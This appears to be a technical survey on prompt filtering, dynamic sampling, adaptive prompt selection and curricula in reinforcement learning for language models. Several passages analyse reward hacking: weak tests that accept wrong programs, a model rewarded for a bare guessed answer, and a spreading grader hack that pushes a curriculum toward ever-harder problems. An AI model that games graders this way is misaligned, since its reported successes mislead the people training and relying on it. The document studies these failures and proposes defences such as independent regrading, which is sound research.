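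- **TRL**, from Hugging Face, doesn't support dynamic sampling. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* notes this beside its settings for reproducing *DAPO*, which do include the length penalty. A run with those settings therefore has the side reward but not the filter.
- **prime-rl**, from Prime Intellect, has an optional gate that rejects a group if all its advantages fall inside a chosen range, and then samples a replacement. Those advantages come from the total reward.

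Prime Intellect's *Algorithms* gives an example range of −0.05 to 0.05. Because prime-rl uses mean-only normalization by default, a gate with this range rejects groups whose advantages come only from very small side rewards. The earlier brevity bonus with a weight of 0.01 produced advantages of at most 0.003, so the gate would reject that all-fail group. But if a keyword earns 0.1 and appears in one of 8 wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of 0.0875 and the group passes the gate.

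The library's own length penalty avoids part of the problem because it scales with the group's pass rate, so it is zero when every answer fails. The penalty is strongest when every answer passes, and such a group can get through the gate solely because its answers differ in length. Without the gate, prime-rl still removes zero-advantage tokens by default, but it doesn't refill the batch.

When the main reward gives partial credit, scores almost never tie exactly (two answers might get 0.50 and 0.51), so the filter should require a minimum spread in the main score. This minimum should exceed both the grader's noise and the spread of the side reward. You can quickly test the filter in any library by giving it a made-up group of wrong answers with different lengths, which it should discard.

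### False passes that look like moderate difficulty

Filtering on the main reward still relies on the grader, and false passes can make a very hard prompt look moderately difficult.

Suppose a model writes a correct program 2% of the time on each of 1,000 programming problems. The tests for 950 of the problems are sound, but the tests for the other 50 accept a quarter of all wrong programs. The measured pass rate on those 50 is therefore 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25, or 26.5%, and about 92% of the programs that pass are wrong.

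A filter with a 20–80% pass-rate band keeps problems that pass between 4 and 12 times in 16 attempts. On average, it keeps 32 of the 50 problems with weak tests and fewer than one of the 950 with sound tests. Hackable problems therefore go from 5% of the set to almost all of it.

Dynamic sampling is less extreme because it accepts any mixed group. With groups of 8, a problem with sound tests produces a mixed group 15% of the time, and one with weak tests does so 91% of the time. Problems with weak tests therefore make up 24% of the groups in the batch instead of 5%. In a real dataset, easier problems with sound tests would lower both shares, but the filter would still keep hard problems with weak tests more often than hard problems with sound ones.

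*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained models on one math problem at a time, using ten problems from each of three difficulty levels. Training on easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved test accuracy. The hard problems, which the starting model had failed in all 8 attempts, had much more variable effects, and many sharply reduced accuracy. On one geometry problem, the model earned the reward by writing the correct answer, 40, with no working. The paper attributes the damage to rewarded guesses, shortcuts and grading errors. This explanation fits the examples it inspected, but the paper doesn't count how often each occurred.

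The remedy is to grade a sample again by an independent method before training on the filtered set:

1. Start with the prompts that look suspicious, such as competition problems with a moderate measured pass rate or problems that a much weaker model passes just as often.
2. Draw five passing rollouts for each and check them with stricter tests, a different model or a person. If half of a prompt's passes are false, five checks will find at least one 97% of the time.
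3. Recalculate the pass rate from the corrected grades. In the example above it would fall from 26.5% to about 2%.
4. Repair the grader or remove the prompt, then apply the filter again.

The second grader needs checking too, since stricter tests can have their own faults, as Zhang's audit showed. It also needs to evaluate more than the final answer. Yu and colleagues rewrote their math problems so that every answer is an integer, which makes grading more reliable but doesn't detect lucky guesses.

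### How much filtering has helped

The best-known evidence is the ablation in *DAPO*, which added techniques one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 30% with ordinary GRPO and 42% with every technique except dynamic sampling. Adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%.

That 8-point gain shrank to 2 points in the reproduction runs in verl's recipe, which scored 52% with dynamic sampling and 50% without it. The test has only 30 problems, so the original gain is 2.4 problems and the later one is less than one problem. Averaging over 32 attempts per problem, as Yu and colleagues did, reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

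Bae and colleagues compared several bands, applied during training to groups of 16. Each figure is an average over five math tests.

| Groups kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Mixed groups only | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| Pass rate between 10% and 90% | 28.4% | Not tested |
| Pass rate between 20% and 80% | 29.8% | Not tested |
| Pass rate between 30% and 70% | 30.1% | 41.8% |
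| Pass rate between 40% and 60% | 29.9% | Not tested |

The paper reports an average of 27.3% for the 3B model when only mixed groups are kept, but the five scores beside that figure average 28.1%. Using 28.1%, removing uniform groups accounts for almost half of the 3B model's gain. Nearly all of the 7B model's gain came from the narrower band instead.

The differences between neighboring rows are too small to rank the bands. For the 3B model, a single AIME problem changes the five-test average by 0.7 points. Runs that filtered out only hard or only easy groups scored between 23.8% and 25.9%, all below the run without a filter. This also suggests a lot of noise, because removing only the all-fail groups and refilling the batch should give the mixed groups more influence, and there is no obvious reason for that to hurt.

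The runs rewarded format and language as well as correctness, but the filter used only correctness. It therefore removed groups in which only the side rewards varied, which may explain part of the benefit. A comparison without side rewards would separate this effect from any other benefit of filtering.

Narrow bands require more rollouts because they reject many suitable prompts by chance. A prompt with a true pass rate of exactly 50% gets 7, 8 or 9 passes in 16 attempts only 55% of the time, so a 40–60% band rejects it 45% of the time, compared with 8% for a 30–70% band. Bae and colleagues found that the narrowest band needed the fewest updates to overtake ordinary GRPO, but the additional rollouts lengthened training overall.

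### Whether to drop the hardest prompts

The reasons for dropping prompts that are too hard are partly practical. These prompts use up rollouts and rarely produce a group with both passes and failures. When they do, the pass is more likely to be a false positive than a pass on an easier prompt. When every rollout in a group fails, the side reward alone determines the update.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters performed better when trained on only the easy and medium problems than when trained on the full dataset. The excluded hard problems were those the starting model had failed in all 8 attempts.

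The same paper found that rarely solved problems are worth keeping. It compared training sets of problems solved at least once in 2, 4 or 8 attempts. Each larger set added harder problems, and performance almost always improved. Some of the gain may come from the increase in size, but the result supports a minimum solve rate close to zero rather than 20% or 30%.

Keeping only groups whose pass rate falls within a band, such as 30–70%, removes far more than dropping groups that are all correct or all wrong. With groups of 16, a prompt with a 10% pass rate produces a mix of correct and wrong answers 81% of the time, but the group falls within the 30–70% band only 1.7% of the time. The trainer therefore discards nearly every correct answer the model produces on that prompt.

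Bae and colleagues defend the middle of the range with a theorem. They measure how much a prompt can teach by the KL divergence between the starting model and the best possible model under the reward and the KL penalty. If β is the penalty's coefficient, they state that

divergence ≥ p(1 − p) ÷ (2β²)

and conclude that prompts with a pass rate of 50% are the most useful. The inequality is false at exactly that point. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, the divergence is 0.120 and the supposed lower bound is 0.125. The proof drops higher-order terms that matter unless β is large.

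When calculated directly, however, with the coefficient of 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used, the divergence is 11.8 at a pass rate of 50% and 20.8 at a pass rate of 4%. By this measure, the model has more to learn from the harder prompt.

But the divergence measures how far the model could move, not how quickly. Bay and Yearick showed that, other things equal, an evenly split group gives the largest single update. Medium-difficulty prompts are therefore a good choice for a short run, but in a longer run the model needs hard prompts to keep improving.

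In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training on prompts at the extremes of the mixed range, which the model rarely solves or rarely fails. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two prompts, one of each kind. The model then had a 22.2% chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem in 8 attempts, compared with 16.8% when it was trained on two prompts chosen by how much their accuracy had varied during training. They also weighted wrong answers differently from correct ones, but std normalization cancels that weight, so the choice of prompts probably explains the gain.

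The hard prompt came from AIME 2025, which was also one of the tests. If the model solved it about one time in eight, as intended, it already had a 66% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts. Learning it perfectly would raise the score by about 1 point, so this overlap doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, an experiment with two prompts is weak evidence about how to filter thousands.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantages of rare correct answers on hard prompts. This would compensate for those prompts rarely entering the batch. It would also amplify the effect of any wrong answer on them that the grader marks correct, so a reliable grader matters more than in ordinary dynamic sampling.

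It seems best to keep any prompt that the model has truly solved at least once, and to set aside, but not delete, those it has never solved in many attempts. Retesting 10,000 of these with 8 rollouts each takes 80,000 rollouts, or about ten training steps at *DAPO*'s batch size. A trainer could do this every few hundred steps and return any prompts the model now solves to the training set. Prompts it still never solves are worth checking for a wrong answer key.

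### Side pressure in the groups that remain

Even a perfect filter leaves groups with both correct and incorrect answers, where a large enough side reward can still give a correct answer a negative advantage. In *GDPO*'s experiment, the ungated length reward lowered accuracy even with dynamic sampling.

Among groups with both passes and failures, a side reward has the most influence when there is only one pass or one failure, because correctness varies least there. If the side reward is unrelated to correctness and has a standard deviation of 0.1, it supplies about 8% of the reward variance in a group with one pass in 8, and about 4% in an evenly split group. Keeping a narrower range of pass rates reduces the side reward's share, but only by discarding the rare successes on hard prompts.

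Filtering out all-pass groups also means that a gated brevity bonus can only rank correct answers within mixed groups. If a group has just one correct answer, there is nothing to rank, and std normalization cancels the bonus completely. The same bonus will therefore likely shorten answers less after uniform groups are removed, particularly on easy prompts, where long answers are often the most wasteful. Keeping some all-pass groups to encourage shorter answers is reasonable if the length reward has a threshold.

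## Choosing prompts by predicted difficulty and ordering them

Dynamic sampling can identify a uniform group only after generating its rollouts. Adaptive sampling tries to avoid this wasted computation by predicting each prompt's pass rate, then using the prediction to choose prompts or set the number of rollouts for each. A curriculum changes prompt difficulty over the whole run as the model improves.

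Fewer uniform groups should also mean fewer groups in which a side reward determines the update. This follows from the arithmetic, but studies of these methods mostly report accuracy and compute, and most of their runs rewarded only correctness.

### Why so many methods aim for a pass rate of one half

If the reward is 0 or 1 and a prompt's pass rate is p, the reward's variance is p(1 − p). The variance peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and to about 0.02 when p is 0.02 or 0.98.

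Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, proves that under std normalization the absolute advantages in a group add up to a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. In a group of 8, they add up to 8 when half the responses pass and 5.3 when only one does. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives a related limit: the gradient from one group can't exceed a constant times that standard deviation. This limits the size of an update but doesn't show how much the model learns from it.

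Prompts of medium difficulty also give the quickest visible gains in pass rate. If an update raises the log-odds of success by a small amount d, the pass rate p rises by about d × p(1 − p). With d = 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 0.2 points at 0.02.

The target is less convincing for a long run, because it treats a prompt with a 10% pass rate the same as one with a 90% pass rate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, estimate the gain in pass rate from one update as p(1 − p)², which peaks at a pass rate of one third. By that estimate, the gain is nine times as large for the harder prompt as for the easier one. Pang and colleagues' two-prompt experiment also favored prompts with pass rates far from the middle.

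A bigger problem is that the trainer has access only to the measured pass rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 hard programming problems, 50 have weak tests that raise their measured pass rate from 2% to 26.5%. Their p(1 − p) is about ten times that of the other problems, so a sampler that draws prompts in proportion to p(1 − p) would pick them 34% of the time. Because their groups are also far more likely to be mixed, they would supply about 76% of the mixed groups, compared with 24% under dynamic sampling. Choosing prompts by predicted difficulty can therefore concentrate training on problems with faulty graders more than discarding uniform groups does.

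### Keeping an estimate for every prompt

*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MoPPS, a method that keeps two numbers for each prompt, α and β, which act as running counts of passes and failures. These numbers define a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and it narrows as the counts grow.

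1. Every prompt starts with α = β = 1, which treats all pass rates as equally likely.
2. At each step the trainer picks a random set of candidate prompts and draws one value from each candidate's distribution.
3. It keeps the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5 and generates rollouts only for those.
4. After grading, it updates the counts for the prompts it used.

Drawing a random value instead of using the mean is called Thompson sampling. When the trainer has little data on a prompt, the drawn value will sometimes be near 0.5, so the prompt gets tried.

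The model changes during training, so old results have to lose weight. With a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, the update is

new α = λ × α + (1 − λ) + passes

new β = λ × β + (1 − λ) + failures

Suppose λ = 0.5 and a prompt gets 1 pass in 8 on its first visit. Then α = 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 and β = 0.5 + 0.5 + 7 = 8, for an estimated pass rate of 0.20. On its second visit, it gets 5 passes in 8, so α = 1 + 0.5 + 5 = 6.5 and β = 4 + 0.5 + 3 = 7.5, and the estimate rises to 0.46. Without forgetting (λ = 1), the counts would be 7 and 11 and the estimate 0.39. The next draw will usually fall within about 0.13 of 0.46, so the prompt is now a strong candidate for selection.

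The forgetting happens only when the trainer visits a prompt, so a hard prompt that the model fails on the first visit may stay out of training long after the model has become able to solve it. After 0 passes in 8 on a first visit, the counts are 1 and 9, and the chance of drawing a value between 0.4 and 0.6 is about 1%, compared with 20% for a prompt the trainer has never tried.

In Qu and colleagues' runs, MoPPS's difficulty predictions ranked prompts fairly well, with a rank correlation above 0.5 against measured pass rates. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MoPPS averaged 51.8% over five math tests, compared with 48.6% for random selection with the same 737,000 rollouts. Dynamic sampling reached 52.0% but needed 2.9 million rollouts. Performance in the random-selection run collapsed during training, so part of MoPPS's lead comes from a weak baseline.

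### Learning about one prompt from others

A separate estimate for each prompt is useful only if the trainer returns to that prompt. Qu and colleagues' run made about 12 visits per prompt. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested MoPPS on a larger dataset with only about three or four visits per prompt. There, MoPPS beat random selection by 0.9 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.6 points on a 7-billion-parameter one. The models and tests also differed, so fewer visits may not fully explain the small gains.

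LEEPS divides the candidate prompts into two sets. The first holds prompts whose latest group was mixed, and the trainer samples from it in proportion to p(1 − p). The second holds prompts that are new or whose latest group was uniform. The trainer estimates the pass rate of each prompt in this second set by averaging the pass rates of similar prompts, which it finds using the model's internal representation of the text. It favors prompts with an estimate near 0.5 and gives lower priority to those it has already tried many times.

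A simple rule is to divide the batch between the two sets so that about 90% of groups should be mixed. If 95% of recent groups from the first set and 60% from the second were mixed, the second set's share x satisfies 0.60x + 0.95(1 − x) = 0.90, so x is about 0.143, or about 37 prompts in a batch of 256.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B rollouts | 7B accuracy | 7B rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 37.0% | 573,000 | 45.2% | 369,000 |
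| Dynamic sampling | 38.0% | 1,260,000 | 45.6% | 768,000 |
| MoPPS | 38.0% | 573,000 | 45.8% | 369,000 |
| LEEPS | 39.2% | 573,000 | 47.5% | 369,000 |

LEEPS used less than half as many rollouts as dynamic sampling and cut training time from 10.4 to 6.8 hours on the smaller model and from 16.4 to 12.1 on the larger one. The accuracies are averages over six math tests, with no measure of how much they vary between training runs, so a lead of 1 or 2 points is only suggestive. Much of the gain depended on the similar-prompt estimates. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with random choices within the second set, accuracy fell to 37.5% and 45.9%.

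Koyluoglu shares information between prompts more crudely, by grouping them into nine bins according to how many of eight attempts the untrained model passes. The trainer estimates the current reward spread of each bin and uses Thompson sampling to choose bins, so visiting one prompt improves the estimate for thousands. This suits short runs, in which the trainer never visits most prompts. In these 250-step experiments, it visited each prompt an average of at most 0.21 times.

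### How much choosing prompts helps

Koyluoglu's study is also the most careful comparison with random selection. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on math in ten combinations of batch size and group size, using the same number of rollouts for both methods. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method, and each setting was run with two seeds, for a total of 168 runs. Choosing prompts by bin raised accuracy in seven of the ten combinations, by 0.64 points on average. The best accuracy was 42.9% with bins and 41.6% with random selection, compared with 37.5% before training.

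All three losses came with only four prompts per step. The learning rate also mattered. The average gain was 0.26 points when both methods used one rate and 1.31 points when both used another. A study that compares two methods at a single setting can therefore make either look better.

One combination, with 8 prompts per step and groups of 8, also included other methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Uniform groups in the update | Rollouts per step |
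|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Filtering before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Fixed weights favoring harder solvable bins | 41.6% | 19% | 64 |
| Choosing bins during training | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

Single runs vary by about 0.8 points, so neighboring rows may differ only by chance. This was also one of the two combinations in which bin selection gained most. Still, fixed choices made before training recovered between half and two-thirds of bin selection's advantage.

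The rollout counts exclude those used to sort the prompts. Sorting took eight attempts at each of 37,970 problems, or 303,760 rollouts, 19 times as many as one of these training runs. Bin selection saved about 18,000 rollouts per run compared with dynamic sampling, so it would take about 17 runs on the same dataset to save as many rollouts as the sorting used. Koyluoglu suggests measuring only part of the dataset or predicting the bins from the text, which could change the number of runs needed.

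Bin selection removed between 55% and 96% of uniform groups, but the share it removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy (r ≈ 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to +0.63). The gain was larger when each step drew on a wider mix of bins. However, forcing a wider mix within a fixed setup improved accuracy much less than expected from that pattern, so the mix may not be the cause.

This null result may not hold for runs with a side reward. Koyluoglu's math runs rewarded only correctness, so uniform groups wasted rollouts but didn't push the model in any direction. With a side reward, these groups can train the model to be brief or to use a keyword, so removing them could matter much more.

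### Giving hard prompts more rollouts

All the methods so far choose which prompts to use and give each the same number of rollouts. Others keep the prompts and change the number. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^G, and it rises as follows:

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 93 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 73% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 61% |
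| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 9% |

At a pass rate of 0.02, increasing a group from 8 rollouts to 64 makes it about five times as likely to be mixed. But splitting the same 64 rollouts evenly among eight such prompts would yield 1.2 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.73 from the single large group. A large group makes sense when the trainer wants that particular prompt solved, or when the rollouts would otherwise go to prompts the model has mastered.

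The second case is the idea behind *Knapsack RL*. It keeps the total number of rollouts fixed and treats each possible allocation as an item with a cost and a value, where

value = chance of a mixed group × p(1 − p)²

A standard optimization routine then finds the most valuable allocation of rollouts, using pass rates from the previous pass through the data. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.35 reaches a given value with 4 rollouts, whereas one with a pass rate of 0.19 needs 16. Prompts that the model always solved get 2 rollouts, and prompts it never solved get the remaining rollouts. Some prompts received as many as 93 rollouts.

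Li and colleagues trained four models for 1,000 steps with an average of 8 rollouts per prompt. Compared with an equal allocation of rollouts, their method raised average accuracy from 45.9% to 49.7% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.2% to 47.5% on a 7-billion-parameter one. They also report a rise from 59.2% to 61.9% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. But averaging the individual equal-allocation scores in the way that reproduces the paper's other averages gives 61.3%, not 59.2%, which would reduce the gain to 0.6 points.

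The large allocations helped the model solve few of the hardest prompts. At the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter model never solved 3,596 of the 17,917 training problems, compared with 3,793 under equal allocation. It always solved 9,274, compared with 8,676 under equal allocation, a difference about three times as large. Most of the benefit seems to have come from prompts the model could already solve some of the time.

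Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, finds hard prompts by testing them. It budgets 16 rollouts per prompt but runs only 8 at first. The other 8 go into a shared pool for prompts whose first rollouts all failed. Each of these prompts gets 2 more rollouts at a time until one passes or the pool runs out. The trainer then discards many of the wrong answers and most of each group whose rollouts all passed or all failed, leaving an average of 4.6 rollouts per prompt for the update.

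This cut total computation by about 48% and the time per step from 34.3 to 19.1 minutes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the saving came from the smaller updates, since the model generated as many rollouts as before. The share of prompts whose rollouts all failed fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 34.5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). On a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 46.9% to 48.0% (p = 0.05). The gain on code was clearer, from 23.8% to 26.4%.

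Reinforce-Ada, an earlier method from 2025, also samples answers to a prompt in rounds. According to Koyluoglu, sampling continues until the group has enough correct and incorrect answers or reaches a cap, and the trainer then keeps a balanced selection of them.

With a flawed grader, a pass is least trustworthy on the hardest prompts, which is where all these methods search most for one. Suppose the model solves a prompt once in 1,000 attempts and the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers. With 64 rollouts, the chance of at least one genuine pass is 6%, and the chance of at least one false pass is 47%. A method that stops at the first accepted answer would stop at a false one about 91% of the time. If advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a lone false pass also gets a larger advantage in a larger group. Passes that needed many extra rollouts are therefore worth checking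 with a second grader before they enter the update.

Extra rollouts can also strengthen the effect of a side reward. If every answer still fails, the larger group is more likely to contain a rare keyword or an unusually short answer. Unless the side reward is gated or the trainer drops the group, the extra computation then trains the model only on the side reward.

### Curricula

The oldest kind of curriculum sorts the data into stages and trains on easy problems before hard ones. A common variant removes mastered prompts between stages. Koyluoglu cites POLARIS, a training recipe that first drops problems the model solves in all 8 attempts, then drops those with accuracy above 90% at the end of each stage. This approach takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it can't adjust the difficulty within a stage.

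Two other designs adapt more closely to the model's performance during training. According to the summary in *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), AdaRFT keeps a target difficulty and adjusts it based on recent rewards. If the goal is for about half the answers to pass, the target rises when 70% of recent answers pass and falls when 30% do. The trainer then picks prompts with difficulty labels close to the target.

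Self-Evolving Curriculum chooses difficulty levels with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Ideally, the payoff would be learning progress, or how much the model improves after training on a level, but measuring that takes a lot of computation. According to Li and colleagues, the method uses advantage estimates instead.

That choice matters when a run has side rewards. If the payoff is the average absolute advantage of the total reward, an evenly split group scores 1 and a group with one pass in 8 scores 0.66. The earlier group of four wrong answers with a tiny brevity bonus scores 0.89, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the bonus up. The bandit would then rank a level the model can't solve at all among the best to train on. Using the standard deviation of the raw reward as the payoff would largely avoid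 this, since it is 0.5 for the even split and 0.002 for the four wrong answers. Computing the payoff from the main reward alone would avoid it completely.

### How curricula compare with random order

A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of rollouts, as Koyluoglu's does. That study also tested the scheduler from SPaCe, a published curriculum that groups similar prompts and favors groups where the model's reward is low. With 21 groups based on topic and difficulty, SPaCe scored 40.7% and random order scored 40.2%, a difference well within the noise. More than half the prompts SPaCe selected were ones the untrained model had never solved.

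Early gains don't always last. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts with a high learning signal and reuses them later in training. It reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but then leveled off while ordinary training caught up. Koyluoglu's method, however, kept its advantage when the runs continued to 1,000 steps. Over the last 400 steps, its lead averaged 1.3 points in one setup and 1.1 in the other.

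The same study found a more limited benefit for an agent that writes financial research reports. A language model graded each report against a list of criteria, and only 1.1% of groups had no spread in reward. The curriculum used 45% as many rollouts as random order to reach about the same score, but further training didn't improve the score. The study ran each method only once, so the reduction in rollouts could be partly luck, and achieving it required stopping at the right checkpoint.

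These results support adaptive selection more than a fixed easy-to-hard order. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also describes a difficulty curriculum, but it compares models trained on different sets of problems, so it doesn't test whether reordering the same problems helps.

### Where a schedule can go wrong

**Difficulty labels may not fit the model.** The math dataset that Koyluoglu used has difficulty labels measured on a stronger model. These labels correlated at −0.64 with the smaller model's pass rate, but identified only about a third of the prompts that gave it uniform groups. Human labels carry a similar risk, since a problem that takes a person many steps may be routine for a model. Running the current model on a few hundred prompts from each level before training would show whether its pass rate falls as the labeled difficulty rises.

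**Skills can fade when training drops their prompts.** Once a schedule moves on from easy problems, training no longer shows whether the model can still solve them. Koyluoglu's runs show no clear sign of fading, since the model stopped solving about as many test problems with bin selection (28 of 500) as with random order (26 of 500). But those runs lasted only 250 steps. Bin selection also gave almost no training to the 34% of problems that the untrained model had never solved, even though its design allows abandoned bins to return.

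Reserving perhaps a tenth of each batch for randomly chosen prompts would help with both problems. It would also make the model's progress easier to track. Adaptive selection changes which prompts enter the batch, so a drop in the share of prompts where every sampled answer fails may reflect easier prompts rather than a better model. The randomly chosen prompts would still be a fair sample of the dataset.

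**A hacked reward can make the schedule choose problems that are too hard.** Suppose AdaRFT aims for a 50% pass rate, and the model learns a trick that makes the grader accept 60% of its wrong answers. On problems the model truly solves half the time, the measured pass rate is 80%, so AdaRFT raises the difficulty. On problems it truly solves 5% of the time, the measured rate is still 62%, so the difficulty rises again, even though 92% of the passes are now wrong answers. Even problems with no correct solution would pass 60% of the time, so the difficulty would keep rising until it reached the maximum.

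A bandit that follows learning progress has the same weakness, because a spreading hack looks like rapid improvement. A selector that aims for a 50% pass rate instead favors a hackable prompt while the hack is spreading, then drops the prompt as mastered once the hack nearly always works. A trainer can guard against all three problems by checking the measured pass rate against an independent grader before updating the schedule, at least on a sample from each difficulty level.

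### Evidence on side rewards and hacking

| Method | What it adjusts | Main reported benefit | Side reward in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoPPS | Prompts | Similar accuracy to dynamic sampling with about a quarter of the rollouts | None in math; format in two other tasks |
| LEEPS | Prompts | 2 points over random selection | None |
| Koyluoglu's bins | Prompts | 0.64 points on average over random selection | None in math or code |
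| Knapsack RL | Rollouts per prompt | About 2 to 4 points on three of four models | None |
| AERO | Rollouts per prompt | About half the computation at similar accuracy | None |

The benefits come from different models and tests, so the rows don't rank the methods.

MoPPS comes closest to a test with a side reward. In a number puzzle and a geometry task, Qu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but four are well formatted, normalizing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. This signal is as strong as the one from a group in which half the answers are correct. The dynamic sampling they used for comparison kept any group whose total reward varied, so it would have kept this one. MoPPS would probably have avoided the prompt, because rewards totaling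 0.4 over eight answers imply a very low pass rate. The result tables report only accuracy and rollouts, so we can't tell whether this difference affected what the models learned.

The best evidence linking difficulty to bad habits is the single-problem training in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*. In its representative runs, the reward on a hard problem rose only as the model moved much further from its starting point than it did on easier problems. Damage to other skills often appeared only after many updates. These results are a reason to be careful with very hard prompts, but the study didn't test whether adaptive sampling prevents the damage.

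Wang's experiment with agents is the most direct test of removing groups: dropping the all-fail ones prevented the collapse caused by the prediction reward. Prompt selection protects less well because it leaves some uniform groups in training. With Koyluoglu's bins, the share of groups that were still uniform ranged from 1.4% with groups of 32 to about 27% with groups of 4, and std normalization would give a side reward full strength in all of them. Repeating Wang's experiment with adaptive sampling, and logging the all-fail share alongside the side reward, would show whether the remaining uniform groups are few enough to be safe.

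## Getting a useful signal from prompts the model always fails or passes

Filtering and adaptive sampling steer training away from prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward. Other methods keep these prompts and distinguish their rollouts using a new source of information, such as more attempts, an easier version of the task, an answer key, a judge, or an assumption about what a promising failure looks like. The value of each method depends on whether its signal favors rollouts that are closer to solving the task or only ones that look different.

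When a model fails every attempt at a prompt, the length limit is worth checking first. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, eight times on each of a set of harder math problems. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer, it failed every attempt on 33.1% of them. With about 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 10.6%, so most of the problems that looked unsolvable only needed a higher limit.

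### Searching harder

*EFRame* spends extra attempts only on prompts that the model fails at first. Wang and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Sample 5 rollouts per prompt and use the mixed groups as usual.
2. If all 5 fail, sample 20 more at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.
3. Compute advantages among the 20, then keep only the passes.
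4. Store rollouts with large advantages and train on stored ones again every five steps.

If one of the 20 passes, its advantage is √19, or +4.36. Step 3 discards more than 95% of the second-round rollouts.

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.4% on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. It reached 50.8% with ordinary GRPO using 5 rollouts and 55.2% with *EFRame*, which took 35% longer per step. The paper's headline improvement of 36.5% is how much larger EFRame's 16.8-point gain over the untrained model is than GRPO's 12.3-point gain. On four other visual reasoning tests, EFRame beat GRPO by an average of 0.9 points.

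Without the stored rollouts, the extra search gave lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues think that the effect of a single update from a rare success fades quickly and that the update makes the model's output more random. Keeping the second-round failures raised the training score but barely improved the test score.

Storing passes also makes a false pass more harmful, because training reuses it repeatedly. Checking second-round passes before storing them would take little work, because there are so few.

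### Making the task easier

Lu and colleagues tested how much a hint helps without any training. They took 98 math problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt without hitting the length limit. For each problem, a stronger model used a verified solution to write one simpler subproblem that needed some of the same reasoning. With the solved subproblem in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Lucky retries explain little of this gain, since eight fresh attempts without help solved only 9.5% of a larger set of about 1,250 failed problems.

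Their training method doesn't put hints in the prompt. It uses the solutions to the hard problems to build new ones:

1. Teacher models attempt the hard problem until one reaches the known answer.
2. A teacher splits the problem into two or three easier subproblems, then splits those again, up to three levels deep. A split survives only if seeing the solved subproblems helps at least one weaker model with the problem above them.
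3. A teacher writes harder variants of the smallest subproblems and combines them, level by level, into new full problems with the same structure as the original.
4. The trainer keeps a new problem if the model being trained passes it between 1 and 7 times in 8, with at least one correct answer finishing within the length limit.

Training on these problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average score on eight math tests from 61.2% to 69.8%, and DeepSeek v4 Flash's from 72.4% to 77.9%. When gpt-oss-120b was instead trained on just the solvable mixed problems filtered from the original collection, it scored 67.0%, which is 2.8 points lower.

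Those scores also come from tests with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. With twice that limit, the untrained model scored 75.9% and the trained one 77.4%, so much of the gain probably came from learning to finish within the limit. Results on a set of 47 very hard competition problems are better evidence of new ability, because accuracy rose from 16.2% to 27.1% even with the longer limit.

After training, the model solved only 25.0% of the 1,250 original hard problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model on its second try. Building the new problems took roughly 220,000 generated tokens per original problem.

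Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, keep the original problem but grade steps on the way to it. Before training, a model writes a chain of sub-questions for each problem, along with their answers, which the trained model never sees. If fewer than half of the 8 ordinary rollouts pass, the trainer replaces them with 8 new ones that must answer the sub-questions in order and then the main question. With four sub-questions, the reward works like this:

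- Each correct sub-answer earns 0.125, but only if all the earlier ones are correct too.
- A correct main answer adds 0.5, but only if all four sub-answers are correct.

An all-fail group can now have differences in reward, because a rollout that completes three steps earns more than one that completes none. But the rule also gives 0 to a rollout that gets the main answer right and the first sub-question wrong, which is less than a rollout earns for answering only the first sub-question. This discourages lucky guesses, but it also penalizes a valid solution that takes a different route.

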